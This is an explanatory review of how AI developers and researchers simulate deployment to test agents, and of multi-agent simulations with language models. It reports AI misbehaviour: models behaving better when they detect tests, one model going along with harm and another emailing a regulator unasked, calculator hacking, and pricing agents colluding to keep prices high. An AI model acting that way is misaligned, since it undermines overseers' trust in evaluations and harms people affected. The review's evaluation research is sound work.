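A company can also simulate its tools' results without simulating the systems behind them. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell et al., 2026) describes how the Brazilian bank Nubank tests agents that help customers with missing or damaged cards. Unlike OpenAI, Nubank invents the customers as well as the tool results, so whole conversations can unfold. Each simulated customer has a problem, a writing style and some account data. When the agent looks up a card, the simulator returns a correctly formatted record that agrees with earlier results in the conversation.

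Alcobaça and colleagues chose not to simulate the bank's systems behind the tools, because a test must not touch real customer data and they think other methods are better for testing the tools themselves. The simulation can show an agent ordering a replacement for the wrong card, but not whether the bank's computers would process the order, how long they would take or what else the order might change.

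The simulated customers are not very realistic. They typically wrote 111 words per conversation, compared with 19 for real customers, and sent six messages instead of three. Seven experts read 100 conversations, half of them simulated, and correctly classified 77. But the simulation is meant to help the bank choose which versions of an agent to try on real customers, so it only has to detect large differences between versions.

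The evidence that a detailed simulation can predict an agent's failures after release is encouraging but limited. Across four earlier versions of an agent, simulated and real failure scores had a correlation of 0.74, and the simulation correctly identified the best and worst versions. But with only four points, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about a quarter of the time. A simpler simulator, in which two language models played the customer and the tools without a detailed plan, had a correlation of −0.09 and ranked the best version last.

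Nubank then used the simulation to develop a new agent over five versions. The first version unnecessarily passed 22.4 per cent of conversations to a person. This rose to 34.0 per cent in two of the middle versions and fell to 16.0 per cent in the last. In a live test, the share of customers who finished without asking for a person was 4.9 percentage points higher with the new agent than with the older one. Nubank later tried 29 configurations of the agent with other networks in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. The configuration it chose raised that share by a further 8.8 points in a live test, with no significant change in customer satisfaction.

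These results show that the whole process produced better agents, but not that the simulator rejected the right versions, because the rejected ones were never tried on real customers. Two of the paper's authors also work for the company that makes the simulator. Still, the simulation clearly helped find specific faults. The network that Nubank eventually chose failed at looking up the status of a card in 35.2 per cent of simulated conversations, compared with 2.4 per cent for the existing one. The developers revised its instructions to reduce these failures before any customer used it.

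### Whether the network recognises the test

Realism also matters in tests for misbehaviour because a network that recognises a test may behave better than it would in normal use. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog reports that this has already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

Williams and colleagues measured recognition in three ways. They asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 whether each conversation was a test. They also searched the reasoning that GPT-5.2 had written before its replies for statements that it was being tested for alignment, and for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how somebody might be overseeing or grading it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* gives these rates, in per cent:

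| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Alignment tests | Ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.38 | 5.12 | 99.99–100 | 98.89–100 |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018 | 0.007 | 1.20–26.80 | 0 |
| Metagaming | 0.12 | 0.076 | 61.87–76.03 | 0.84–29.06 |

The copy of GPT-5.2 mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. When it mistook a real conversation for a test, the user was often trying out the network's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. Replayed conversations contain the same messages, so the similar rates are unsurprising.

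The rates are slightly lower in the replay than in real use, which may be a sign of missing detail. In a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one reply suggests that networks often suspect a test when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, and that this happens less in a replay without simulated tools. The simulated refund agent had a similar fault, because its complete order records were tidier than real ones.

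### Making invented tests more realistic

Researchers can't always start from real conversations, because the situations they worry about rarely occur. Instead, they often use Petri, a tool from Anthropic in which an "auditor" network invents a scenario and plays both the user and the tools. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to make these tests harder for the tested network to recognise.

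Their first technique has the auditor draft several versions of each step. A copy of the network under test criticises whatever looks artificial, the auditor rewrites the drafts, and the copy picks the most realistic one. The second technique is for coding tests, and runs the network inside the software that programmers actually use with it, with the usual instructions and tools. Ahlqvist and colleagues measured realism by showing the network a complete test and a real conversation and asking it to rank them. These are the shares of pairs, in per cent, in which it ranked the test as more realistic:

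| Network | Ordinary test | With criticism and rewriting | Ordinary coding test | In real coding software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 26 | 9 | 21 |
| Opus 4.8 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 6 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14 | 23 | 1 | 3 |

In coding tests, combining the techniques worked better than using either alone. The results are still far below the 49.5 per cent for OpenAI's simulated tools, but that comparison is unfair to Petri because OpenAI gave its judge two endings to the same real task, while Petri's tests were entirely invented.

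As the tests became more realistic, they drifted away from the situation the researchers had asked for. They also revealed different misbehaviour. In ordinary tests, Sonnet 4.6 refused harmful requests that were stated openly. In the realistic ones, it sometimes went along with harm that was part of routine work, even after identifying the problem in its reasoning. GPT-5.5 misbehaved less in the realistic tests, mainly because those tests no longer provoked drastic steps such as emailing a regulator without being asked.

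Ahlqvist and colleagues also tried using the extra computation for much longer tests with several branches. The worst branches contained more worrying behaviour than the realistic tests but looked less realistic. The longer tests are probably better for a researcher who wants to find as many failures as possible, but someone who suspects that a network behaves well only when it detects a test has more reason to use the realistic ones.

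### Using public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of one million conversations. Its creators gave people free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 in return for permission to publish their conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with each of three networks. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two networks would misbehave less, they were right 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

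*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five networks and found a correlation of 0.65 between WildChat forecasts and real rates. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking about as often in the old conversations as in real use, although the behaviour was new with that network. Conversations can therefore trigger a failure without containing an earlier example of it.

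The forecasts were much worse for misbehaviour related to tools and long tasks. About two thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample had no more than two user messages, so those conversations contain little work of this kind. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for these behaviours as for the rest. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times across all the misalignment categories, so the direction of the difference is more trustworthy than its size.

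Outsiders usually can't see a network's private reasoning either. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, the average error for misalignment rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. But Sheahan and Carroll found that the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. A grader who sees only a confident answer can't easily tell that the network was uncertain.

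### Failures too rare to appear

A replay can show only failures that occur in the conversations someone happened to sample. If a failure occurs independently with probability $p$ in each conversation, the chance of seeing it at least once in $N$ conversations is

$1-(1-p)^N$

A replay of one million conversations has a 9.5 per cent chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million. A 95 per cent chance would require replaying about 30 million. Yet in a service with 100 million conversations a day, the failure would occur about ten times a day. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages.

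Seeing a failure once may not be enough to notice a new pattern. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They assumed that their search would catch any kind that appeared at least ten times. Under that assumption, and allowing for chance variation, they could rule out only new kinds that occur in more than 2.9 per 100,000 conversations, or about 20 expected cases in the sample.

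A developer can measure rare failures better by sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards. Suppose a failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations, but only in the 1 per cent that concern medicines, where it occurs once in 1,000. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain one case on average. A sample of 100,000 conversations about medicines would contain about 100, and multiplying the failure rate in that sample by 1 per cent gives the overall rate. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling for future versions. It works only if the developer has some idea which conversations the failures occur in.

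Larger samples of old conversations can't help if the failure requires an ability that the old network didn't have. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a network built to work alone for very long periods, which misbehaved during internal use in ways that the company's earlier tests had not captured. If a future network deceives users without revealing it in its reasoning, the grader may also miss the deception, both in the replay and after release. The forecast and the measured rate would then agree, but both would be too low. For these failures, developers still need tests that create the dangerous situation on purpose, even though the network is more likely to recognise them as tests.

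## Choosing the agents in a multi-agent simulation

Replaying recorded conversations can't show how agents affect one another, because each new reply would change what the others do next. To study these effects, a modeller has to simulate all the agents and decide how each one makes its choices. The usual options are fixed rules, learning algorithms and language models.

### Rules, learning algorithms and language models

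A fixed rule specifies what an agent does in each situation. *Too Human to Model* (Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell, 2025) gives the example of the Bass model, which describes how new products spread. In each step, usually a year, advertising persuades an agent to adopt the product with probability $p$. Its neighbours persuade it with probability $q$ times the share of them who have already adopted. With $p = 0.01$ and $q = 0.15$, an agent with 4 adopters among its 10 neighbours adopts with probability 1 − 0.99 × (1 − 0.15 × 0.4) = 0.069. A modeller can change $q$ and run the simulation again to see how much neighbours matter.

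A learning algorithm works out its own rule from the results of its actions. Q-learning, a classic example, keeps a table with an estimated long-run value for every action in every situation. After each action it updates the estimate:

$Q_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(\text{profit now} + \delta \times \text{best value in the next situation})$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast the estimate changes and $\delta$ sets how much future profits count. Suppose a seller's current estimate of the value of charging 5 euros is 50. It charges that price, earns 6, and moves to a situation where the best action has an estimated value of 60. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.95$, the new estimate is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × (6 + 57) = 51.3. The algorithm also sometimes tries random actions, since it might otherwise never find a better one.

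A language-model agent receives a text description of its situation and replies with a choice. It needs no table and no training in the particular market, but nobody has written down the rule it follows.

| | Fixed rules | Learning algorithms | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the modeller controls** | Every rule and number | The learning formula, the goal and the amount of random trial | The network, its instructions, its memory and what it sees |
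| **What is hard to see** | How the decisions add up | Why the agents learned this behaviour and not another | Why an agent made even a single choice |
| **What a run costs** | Very little | Little per decision, but often a great many rounds | Far more per decision, but usually fewer rounds |

The number of rounds can matter as much as how long each one takes. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that learning algorithms that see only their own profits need between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to settle on a price. If a language model took one second per round, 10 million rounds would take 116 days.

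### Imitations and specimens

Whether a language-model agent is worth the expense depends first on whether the simulation is meant to represent people or AI agents. An agent that stands in for a person is an imitation, like the simulated customers in Chen's study, and the modeller has to show that it behaves as people do. In a simulation of AI agents, it can be an example of the thing under study. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) distinguishes its study of AI agents as a new kind of economic agent from other research that uses language models to simulate human subjects.

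Whether to correct an agent's error depends on whether the agent is an imitation of a person or a specimen of the AI system being studied. Suppose a purchasing agent in the online marketplace misreads "case" as "box" and orders twelve times too much coffee. A modeller studying how human buyers behave should remove the error, but one predicting what the marketplace's 500 agents will do should keep it, because the real agents may make the same mistake.

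A real agent used in a simulation still has to match the one being studied. The marketplace's agents run on a particular version of a network, with instructions from their companies, a budget and a connection to the stock records. If the modeller tests an older version with a one-line instruction and no stock records, the result is accurate for a setup that nobody uses. The other agents in the simulation matter too, since an agent may behave differently when it competes with copies of itself than when it competes with different agents.

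### The same market with two kinds of seller

Economists have used learning algorithms and language models to study whether pricing software will keep prices high without being told to. Their standard setting is Bertrand competition, in which sellers repeatedly set prices and buyers favour lower prices.

Suppose two sellers pay 4 euros for a box of paper, and each week 100 buyers will pay up to 10 euros for one. If both sellers charge 10, each sells 50 boxes and earns 300 euros a week. A seller who cuts the price to 9.90 takes all the buyers and earns 590. The other seller then has the same reason to go lower, so competition should push the price down to about 4. But if the rival responds to a price cut by charging very little for several weeks, the seller who cut first gains 290 euros once and then loses up to 300 a week. High prices can therefore last if both sellers expect retaliation.

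In 2020, Emilio Calvano and coauthors showed that Q-learning sellers can arrive at high prices by trial and error. Fish and colleagues report that, given enough time, these sellers learned to answer a price cut with low prices that gradually returned to normal. This showed that sellers can reach high prices without language or any intention to cooperate. Critics doubted that this would happen in practice, because the training is long and costly and competitors could easily exploit such a seller.

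Fish and colleagues put language-model agents in the same kind of market. In each period the agents saw every price and their own sales, but not the formula for demand. Their instructions, written in everyday language, were to maximise long-term profit and didn't mention cooperation, retaliation or the fact that the competitor was a computer. Prices quickly rose well above the competitive level. In the latest version of the paper, from August 2026, Fish and colleagues report the same result with a newer language model, GPT-5.2.

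The extra detail revealed that prices depended on the wording of the instructions and on the agents' written reasoning, neither of which a Q-learning model can contain. Instructions that repeated the goal of long-term profit led to near-monopoly profits, while instructions that mentioned selling more by lowering the price led to high but less extreme prices. To test the effect of the reasoning, the researchers reset a simulation to an earlier point and replaced an agent's reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The agent then charged substantially more. The researchers could not find out what in the networks' training had led them to avoid price wars. With Q-learning, the modeller at least knows the formula and all the experience that produced the behaviour.

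Bichler and colleagues studied a more competitive market, in which the cheapest seller takes every buyer, as in the paper example. They paired seven standard learning algorithms in all 28 possible ways. After 10 million periods, 25 of the 28 markets were close to the competitive price. But when one algorithm, called UCB, competed with itself, the price stayed 93 per cent of the way from cost to the maximum. For a box of paper, that would be a price of 9.58 euros. Bichler and colleagues also cite evidence that Q-learning's high prices depend on its settings and on both sellers using the same algorithm. Calvano's result is therefore a possible outcome with learning algorithms, but may not be typical.

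The results with language models depended on how the researchers connected the agents to the market. Agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and named one price every period kept prices high when competing with one another. Other agents saw a summary of their own profits and, every 25 periods, gave a probability for each possible price. They moved towards the competitive price. Bichler and colleagues think that a full price history makes it easy to maintain a shared high price, whereas the summary turns pricing into a search in which every failed high price pushes the next one down. This is plausible, but the two arrangements differ in several ways at once, so the comparison can't show which difference matters most.

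*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that differences between the agents in a market generally make high prices harder to sustain, but that pairing a large network with a small one can make them easier to sustain, because the small one follows the large one's price.

Q-learning agents are enough to study the general question of whether software can keep prices high without being told to, and they are easier to analyse. A regulator investigating particular companies needs agents with the same instructions and the same connection to the market as the ones those companies use. Such agents also avoid the problem of slow learning. If sellers change prices every hour, 100,000 periods last more than 11 years, so the price a slow learning algorithm eventually reaches may never matter to a real buyer.

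### A good average from the wrong individuals

A simulation of people can match a group's overall behaviour without matching how its individual members behave. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeated a large human experiment with language-model agents. Each round, every player in a network chose whether to cooperate with all of their neighbours or defect against all of them. With each neighbour, a player earned 7 points if both cooperated, 10 for defecting against a cooperator, and nothing otherwise. A player with three cooperators among four neighbours therefore earned 21 points by cooperating and 30 by defecting.

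One network was a grid of 625 players with four neighbours each. The other had 604 players with between 2 and 16 neighbours each. In a second version of each network, the neighbours changed at random every round. The agents' instructions described the neighbours as human. They also called the two choices "green" and "brown", to make the language models less likely to recognise a famous game. The researchers tried nine models, which cooperated at very different rates, and chose a version of Llama 4 because its overall cooperation rate was closest to the human data.

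Like the people, the agents cooperated less and less in the early rounds and then levelled off. The table gives the average share of rounds in which players cooperated and, in brackets, the standard deviation between individuals, both in per cent:

| Network | People | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed neighbours | 36.8 (17.0) | 29.1 (6.9) |
| Uneven network, fixed neighbours | 40.5 (15.8) | 31.4 (14.8) |
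| Grid, changing neighbours | 29.2 (20.9) | 23.8 (4.7) |
| Uneven network, changing neighbours | 32.2 (20.9) | 36.1 (8.9) |

In three of the four conditions, the agents were far too similar to one another. In the uneven network with fixed neighbours, their spread was nearly right, though some of it may have come from their different numbers of neighbours. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues calculated that, for that network, individual cooperation rates would have to move by an average of 9.1 percentage points to turn the agents' distribution into the human one. The agents' average rate also differs from the human average by 9.1 points, so the whole error is in the average. A single measure of distance can fail to show whether a simulation has the wrong average or the wrong variety.

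The agents also differed from people in how they responded to their neighbours. People's chance of cooperating changed roughly linearly as more of their neighbours cooperated, whereas the agents' responses were often steeper and nonlinear. In the grid with fixed neighbours, the agents' chance of cooperating twice in a row was wrong by 39 percentage points on average. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random reduced this error to 25 points, so a lack of randomness was only part of the problem.

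The match in overall cooperation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers selected the closest of nine networks. Teo (2026) gives another reason for caution in a working draft, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*. Teo tested 360 combinations of network size and settings, and found that a higher temperature, which makes a network's answers more random, widened the spread of choices. This gave the agents some of the variety of a human group without the process that produces it. In a game where four players repeatedly decide how much to put into a shared pot, people start at about half of what they have and then give less each round, but the agents' contributions stayed level or rose, whatever the size of the network.

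Matching the differences between agents, and not just their average behaviour, matters most when a modeller wants to test an intervention. For example, people in two towns might cooperate half the time on average, but in the first town everybody cooperates in half of all rounds, while the second is split evenly between residents who always cooperate and residents who never do. A reward for people who cooperate at least nine times out of ten would go to almost nobody in the first town and to half the residents of the second. A planner couldn't estimate the cost of the reward from a simulation that matched only the average.

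### Five dilemmas

Zeng and colleagues argue that language-model agents can be too detailed for a social model even if they imitate people well. They imagine rebuilding the Bass model with 100 agents, including an enthusiast called Novy and a traditionalist called Stony, who talk about a new product before deciding whether to adopt it. Each attempt to make the model work leads to a new dilemma:

1. A step in the Bass model is a year, but a conversation lasts minutes. Either one conversation has to represent a year of changing opinions, or the modeller has to simulate an enormous number of them.
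2. Natural conversations wander and may never end. Limiting their length and subject makes the model workable but suppresses the spontaneity that was the reason for using language models.
3. The agents need some basis for their decisions. If their instructions tell them to count the adopters among their friends, they are following a rule and don't need to talk. Otherwise, the modeller has to build them a memory and tell them how to use it.
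4. Stony should stay in character when Novy reminds him of a successful demonstration that never took place. But over several decades, Stony should also be able to change his mind for good reasons.
5. The run produces a curve of adoption and a vast quantity of text. If the curve is too steep, there is no $q$ to adjust, and the modeller has to rewrite instructions without knowing which words made the difference.

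This is a thought experiment, so it identifies problems without measuring how bad they are. The first four problems mostly concern imitations of people over long periods. A real purchasing agent does read and write text every week, and it has whatever memory its developer gave it, so a modeller who uses it as a specimen can copy these features. The fifth problem applies to specimens as well, but Fish and colleagues found causes in the pricing experiments by changing a few lines of the instructions or one passage of reasoning. This took far more work than changing $q$.

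Zeng and colleagues still recommend language-model agents where the wording matters, conversations happen in real time and roles stay stable, as in mock trials or training for doctors. They rate these agents as weak for explanation and strong for helping a group of people understand one another.

### Who acts when, and who knows what

A simulation can also give the wrong answer because of how it is set up around its agents. Li and Tao (2026) argue in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* that the order in which agents act, what they can see and what they know at the start may determine the result. Modellers often treat these as technical details.

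The effect can be large in the marketplace. Suppose all 500 agents double their order of paper whenever the price is below 4.20 euros. The price starts at 4.00, and each extra order raises it by 0.04 per cent of that starting price, as in the coin model. If all the agents decide at once, they all see a price of 4.00 and double their orders, which raises the price by 20 per cent to 4.80. If they decide one after another and the price changes after every order, the first 125 agents raise it by 5 per cent to 4.20, and the rest do not double their orders.

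The information agents start with can have a similar effect. A modeller who wants to study how news of a strike at a paper mill spreads might add the news to every agent's instructions. All 500 agents then know immediately, so the modeller has assumed how fast the news spreads instead of measuring it. Li and Tao distinguish between information existing and people being aware of it.

Li and Tao define a simulator as a set of agents together with an explicit environment, a network of connections, a starting state, a schedule for who acts, a mechanism for who sees what, and rules for how actions change the world. The modeller can then change one of these at a time and check whether the conclusion still holds. One objection is that so many rules would leave the language models only describing a process that the rules had already fixed. Li and Tao accept that this can happen, but reply that leaving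 the rules out only moves the assumptions into instructions and software, where they are harder to check.

This argument is a reason to test the schedule before using more realistic agents. If the real marketplace processes orders one at a time, a simulation in which everyone moves at once will exaggerate the price jump however good the agents are. The argument isn't a reason to prefer simple agents, since the marketplace example contains no language model.

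### Using language models to explore

In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) accept that language-model agents tend to behave like an "average persona" and vary too little. Fewer than half of the 21 studies they reviewed explicitly checked the variety of behaviour, and most of those that did found less of it than among people. But Wu and colleagues argue that social simulation is mainly useful for finding patterns and suggesting hypotheses, which doesn't always require accurate individuals. For example, similar language-model agents can still reproduce Schelling's segregated neighbourhoods. When the agents vary too little, they would limit claims to the general direction of a collective pattern.

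They are more sceptical about prediction. A network's training data may include the outcome of a past event, so "predicting" that event is a poor test.

They also acknowledge a weak point in their defence. If agents are nearly identical, a modeller can often calculate what the group will do without simulating it, as in the coin model. Language models are therefore most useful for exploring situations where nobody knows what rule to write. For example, a supplier might offer the marketplace's agents an unusual contract that gives a discount to any buyer who recruits three others. Running a few dozen agents could suggest responses the modeller hadn't thought of, such as forming buying groups. The modeller could then write a simple rule for buying groups and study its effects over thousands of runs.

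### Language models for strategy, rules for the rest

A hybrid simulation uses language models only for the decisions hardest to reduce to rules. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong et al., 2026) uses one to study benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems. Language models play six AI developers, a regulator and four kinds of funder, and decide each month how to divide budgets or whether to intervene. Fixed rules control the test scores, the media and 51 groups of consumers. The software hides some facts, such as the developers' true abilities, from every language model.

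This division saves much computing. If each participant makes one decision per round, the language models make 11 decisions per round, or 440 in a run of 40 rounds. If language models also played the consumer groups, the total would rise to 2,480. The division also makes the results easier to trace, because the rules for scores and sales can be inspected.

The researchers asked whether benchmarks reflect users' satisfaction better when their questions are private. They compared fully public and fully private versions of 13 benchmarks. When language models made the strategic decisions, privacy narrowed the gap between score and satisfaction on 10 benchmarks and widened it on three.

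The gap can widen because, in the simulation, a private test gives slightly different weights to the abilities it measures. Suppose a developer's system scores 0.8 for reasoning and 0.5 for knowledge. A public medical test that weights knowledge at 65 per cent and reasoning at 35 per cent gives it a score of 0.605. If the private version weights them equally, the score rises to 0.65, although the system is no more useful to doctors. If the public score already overstated the system's usefulness, the private score overstates it more.

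Dave and colleagues then replaced the language models with fixed rules and ran everything again, with 50 runs per condition instead of 10. The two versions agreed on the direction of the change for 12 of the 13 benchmarks. This is robustness analysis with the type of agent as the doubtful assumption, and it suggests that the finding doesn't depend on any peculiarity of language models. It also means that the fixed rules, which need less computation, would have been enough for this question. The agreement can't confirm the scoring rules, because both versions share them, and the researchers set the benchmarks' weights by hand. They call the simulation a source of hypotheses and say it doesn't predict any real market.

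Simulating the developers' decisions was still necessary. Applying the public and private weights to the developers' final abilities gave the right direction for all 13 benchmarks, but applying the same weights to their starting abilities gave the wrong direction for three. The results for those three depended on what the developers chose to improve during the run.

For another question, the type of agent may matter much more. A small comparison simulated a benchmark's owner selling extra attempts to developers. The effect on market concentration was in one direction with rule-based planners and in the opposite direction with language models. More runs could show whether that difference is due to chance. If it isn't, the modeller will need evidence of how real developers plan before choosing between the two.

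## Replacing language-model agents with a few parameters

In the benchmark simulation, hand-written rules gave nearly the same answers as the language models they replaced. A modeller can also get the rules from the language models, by sampling some of their decisions and fitting a short formula to use as a surrogate for the agent. In the online marketplace, 500 agents that each decide once a week make 130,000 decisions in five years. If a formula fitted to 2,000 sampled decisions is good enough, the modeller can run those five years on a laptop, and run them again with 5,000 agents.

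In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) proposes a way to tell in advance when replacing language-model agents with a few parameters will work. The paper is a preprint by an independent researcher, and most of the evidence for the method comes from Itkin's own simulations.

### The procedure

1. Find out what each agent perceives and remembers. All the agents may see one figure, such as a price index, or each may see only what its neighbours do. This determines how the surrogate's error should change as the population grows.
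2. Choose an outcome to reproduce, and reject it if agents that decide at random produce it too.
3. Sample decisions from the language model in a range of situations, using the simulation's own prompts.
4. Fit a small model to those decisions, without using the outcome.
5. Calculate from the fitted model how small the error can get.
6. Simulate larger and larger populations of the small model.
7. Compare the outcome with the original simulation's, and check whether the error changes with population size as predicted.

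For one simulated economy, Itkin found that the small model needed at least four inputs and one to two thousand decisions. With fewer inputs, extra decisions didn't help.

### Why the error shrinks and where it stops

Suppose each purchasing agent reads a shortage index $g$ between 0 and 1 and increases its usual order by a fraction $A(g) = g^2$. At an index of 0.5, orders rise by 25 per cent. The slope of the curve there, $A'$, is 1, and the second derivative, $A''$, which measures how much the curve bends, is 2. The simplest surrogate for the whole population is a mean-field model, in which every agent responds to the same average index $g$. Here the model is a single equation that predicts an average increase of $A(g)$.

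If all the agents see the same index, each agent's order differs from $A(g)$ only by its own random variation. If these variations are independent and have standard deviation $s$, the average order of $N$ agents typically differs from $A(g)$ by $s/\sqrt{N}$. The bend in the curve doesn't affect this average, because every agent is at the same point on the curve.

The result changes if each agent misreads the index in its own way:

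1. Agent $i$ reads $g + \delta_i$. The misreadings are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of $\sigma$.
2. If they are small, the agent's response is approximately

$A(g+\delta_i) \approx A(g) + A'\delta_i + \tfrac{1}{2}A''\delta_i^2$

3. In the average over all agents, the positive and negative values of $A'\delta_i$ mostly cancel. What remains is typically $|A'|\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, which shrinks as the population grows.
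4. The squares $\delta_i^2$ are never negative, so they can't cancel. Their average is $\sigma^2$, which leaves an error of

$\text{floor} = \tfrac{1}{2}|A''|\sigma^2$

5. The shrinking part is as small as the floor when $|A'|\sigma/\sqrt{N} = \tfrac{1}{2}|A''|\sigma^2$, or

$N^* = \frac{4A'^2}{A''^2\sigma^2}$

With $\sigma = 0.2$, the floor is 0.04 and $N^*$ is 25. To check this, suppose half the agents read 0.7 and the other half read 0.3. The first half increase their orders by 49 per cent and the second half by 9 per cent. The average increase is 29 per cent, which is 4 percentage points above the 25 per cent that the equation predicts.

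The table gives the typical error if each agent reads the index 0.2 too high or too low at random. For comparison, the middle column assumes that all agents see the same index and their orders vary by 0.2 for other reasons.

| Number of agents | Everyone sees the same index | Each agent misreads it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.100 | 0.108 |
| 25 | 0.040 | 0.057 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| 2,500 | 0.004 | 0.040 |

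Simulating 2,500 agents instead of 100 therefore barely improves the result in the last column. But a modeller who knows how much agents misread the index can remove most of the floor by adding $\tfrac{1}{2}A''\sigma^2$ to the equation, which requires one more parameter.

Shared mistakes are harder to average out. If the agents get the index from five newsletters with independent errors, only those five errors can cancel. The shrinking part is then $0.2/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.09, whether there are 500 agents or 50,000. The modeller needs a separate equation for each newsletter's readers.

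### Testing the method on a simulated economy

*EconAgent* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2023) simulated an economy of 100 households, each played by GPT-3.5. Each month, every household chose how likely it was to work and what share of its wealth to spend. Prices and wages rose when demand for goods exceeded supply and fell when it didn't. Over 20 simulated years, the simulation reproduced two relationships seen in real economies. Output fell when unemployment rose (Okun's law), with a correlation of −0.918, and wages grew more slowly when unemployment was high (the Phillips curve), with a correlation of −0.619. The paper reports that only its language-model households reproduced both.

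Itkin argues that the first relationship is an accounting identity, and the definitions used by Li and colleagues bear this out. In their economy, a month of work always produces the same quantity of goods, and the unemployment rate is the share of months in which people didn't work. So at constant prices,

$\text{output} = \text{constant} \times (1 - \text{unemployment rate})$

If unemployment rises from 4 to 6 per cent, output has to fall from 96 to 94 per cent of its maximum, however households make their decisions. When Itkin let households decide whether to work by tossing a coin, the correlation was −0.998, even stronger than with GPT-3.5. Okun's law therefore fails the second step of the procedure.

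The Phillips curve passes, because nothing in the definitions forces wages to grow faster when unemployment is low. If anything, more work means more goods, which pushes wages down. The relationship has to come from how households behave. Itkin wrote a rule by hand in which households work more when prices rise, then fitted a 12-parameter model to the rule's decisions. The fitted households produced a correlation of −0.57 ± 0.14. When the rule left out the response to prices, the correlation almost vanished.

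Itkin then fitted the model to decisions by a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, at a cost of 44 cents for 3,000 decisions. These are the correlations for 100 households:

| | Plain description of inflation | Stronger description |
|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek answers directly** | −0.43 | +0.04 |
| **DeepSeek reasons first** | −0.73 | −0.66 |

Reasoning strengthened the relationship under both descriptions. Related models that also reasoned first gave −0.78 and −0.84, and Itkin concludes that the exact value depends on the model and the prompt. The results vary so much that it isn't surprising one came close to −0.619. Itkin didn't test decisions by GPT-3.5 itself. The value also depends on the number of households. With the hand-written rule, it went from −0.29 with 20 households to −0.86 with 500, because averaging removes noise that hides the relationship. Modellers should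 therefore compare a surrogate with the original at the same population size before increasing the number of households.

A surrogate that takes little compute to run can also be used to test explanations. Li and colleagues attributed the Phillips curve to households that spend less when they are unemployed. Itkin varied the strength of several responses and found that a spending response took the correlation only to about −0.43, while working more when prices rise could take it to −0.80. This counts against the original explanation but doesn't rule it out, because Itkin tried only one kind of spending response and didn't analyse the original households' decisions.

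### Two failed predictions

Itkin also tested the error formulas. The model fitted to DeepSeek's decisions has two parts, one for spending, which is nearly a straight line, and one for work, which bends sharply. Itkin simulated populations in which households saw the same signal, misread it individually or shared a misreading with their community, and made five predictions for each part.

All five held for spending, but two failed for work. Individual misreadings should have averaged out as the number of households grew, but the error stayed at 0.018 from 100 households to 3,200. Increasing the number of communities from 5 to 80 should have reduced the error by a factor of $\sqrt{80/5} = 4$, but it fell by a factor of only 1.93.

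The bend in the work curve explains both failures. The floor calculated from the curve is 0.018, and with such a floor the second error should fall by a factor of only about 2.0. The formula puts $N^*$ at about 29 for work and 25,000 for spending, so only the error for spending could keep falling. (A different estimate for work gives 140, so $N^*$ is a rough guide.)

Itkin found this explanation after seeing the results. The simulated households in the test were copies of the fitted formula, so the test confirms only that the mathematics describes a population of formulas. A population of language models might behave differently. Although Itkin wrote the predictions down in advance, they became public at the same time as the results, so outsiders can't verify which came first.

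### When single decisions don't predict the group

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, placed 17 language-model agents on a circle. At each step, an agent read a description of where the others were and moved forward, moved back or stayed. The description was either six summary numbers or a histogram of how many agents were in each part of the circle.

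With the summary, GPT-5.4-mini agents gathered in one place in every run where their moves were in the normal direction. They never did so with the histogram. The result was reversed with Claude Haiku 4.5 at the larger of two step sizes. Even putting the same six numbers in a table changed some of GPT's decisions. A modeller who samples decisions with a tidier prompt than the real agents receive may therefore fit the wrong formula.

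The right prompt may not be enough either. When Ezaki and colleagues tested Claude on single decisions with the summary, it tended to move towards a cluster of other agents, but populations of the same agents didn't gather. This may be because the response was shifted to one side, though the researchers haven't shown that. They recommend using a fitted model to predict new group runs under conditions not used in the fitting. The marketplace's operator could do this with 20 real agents for a few weeks before trusting a simulation of 5,000.

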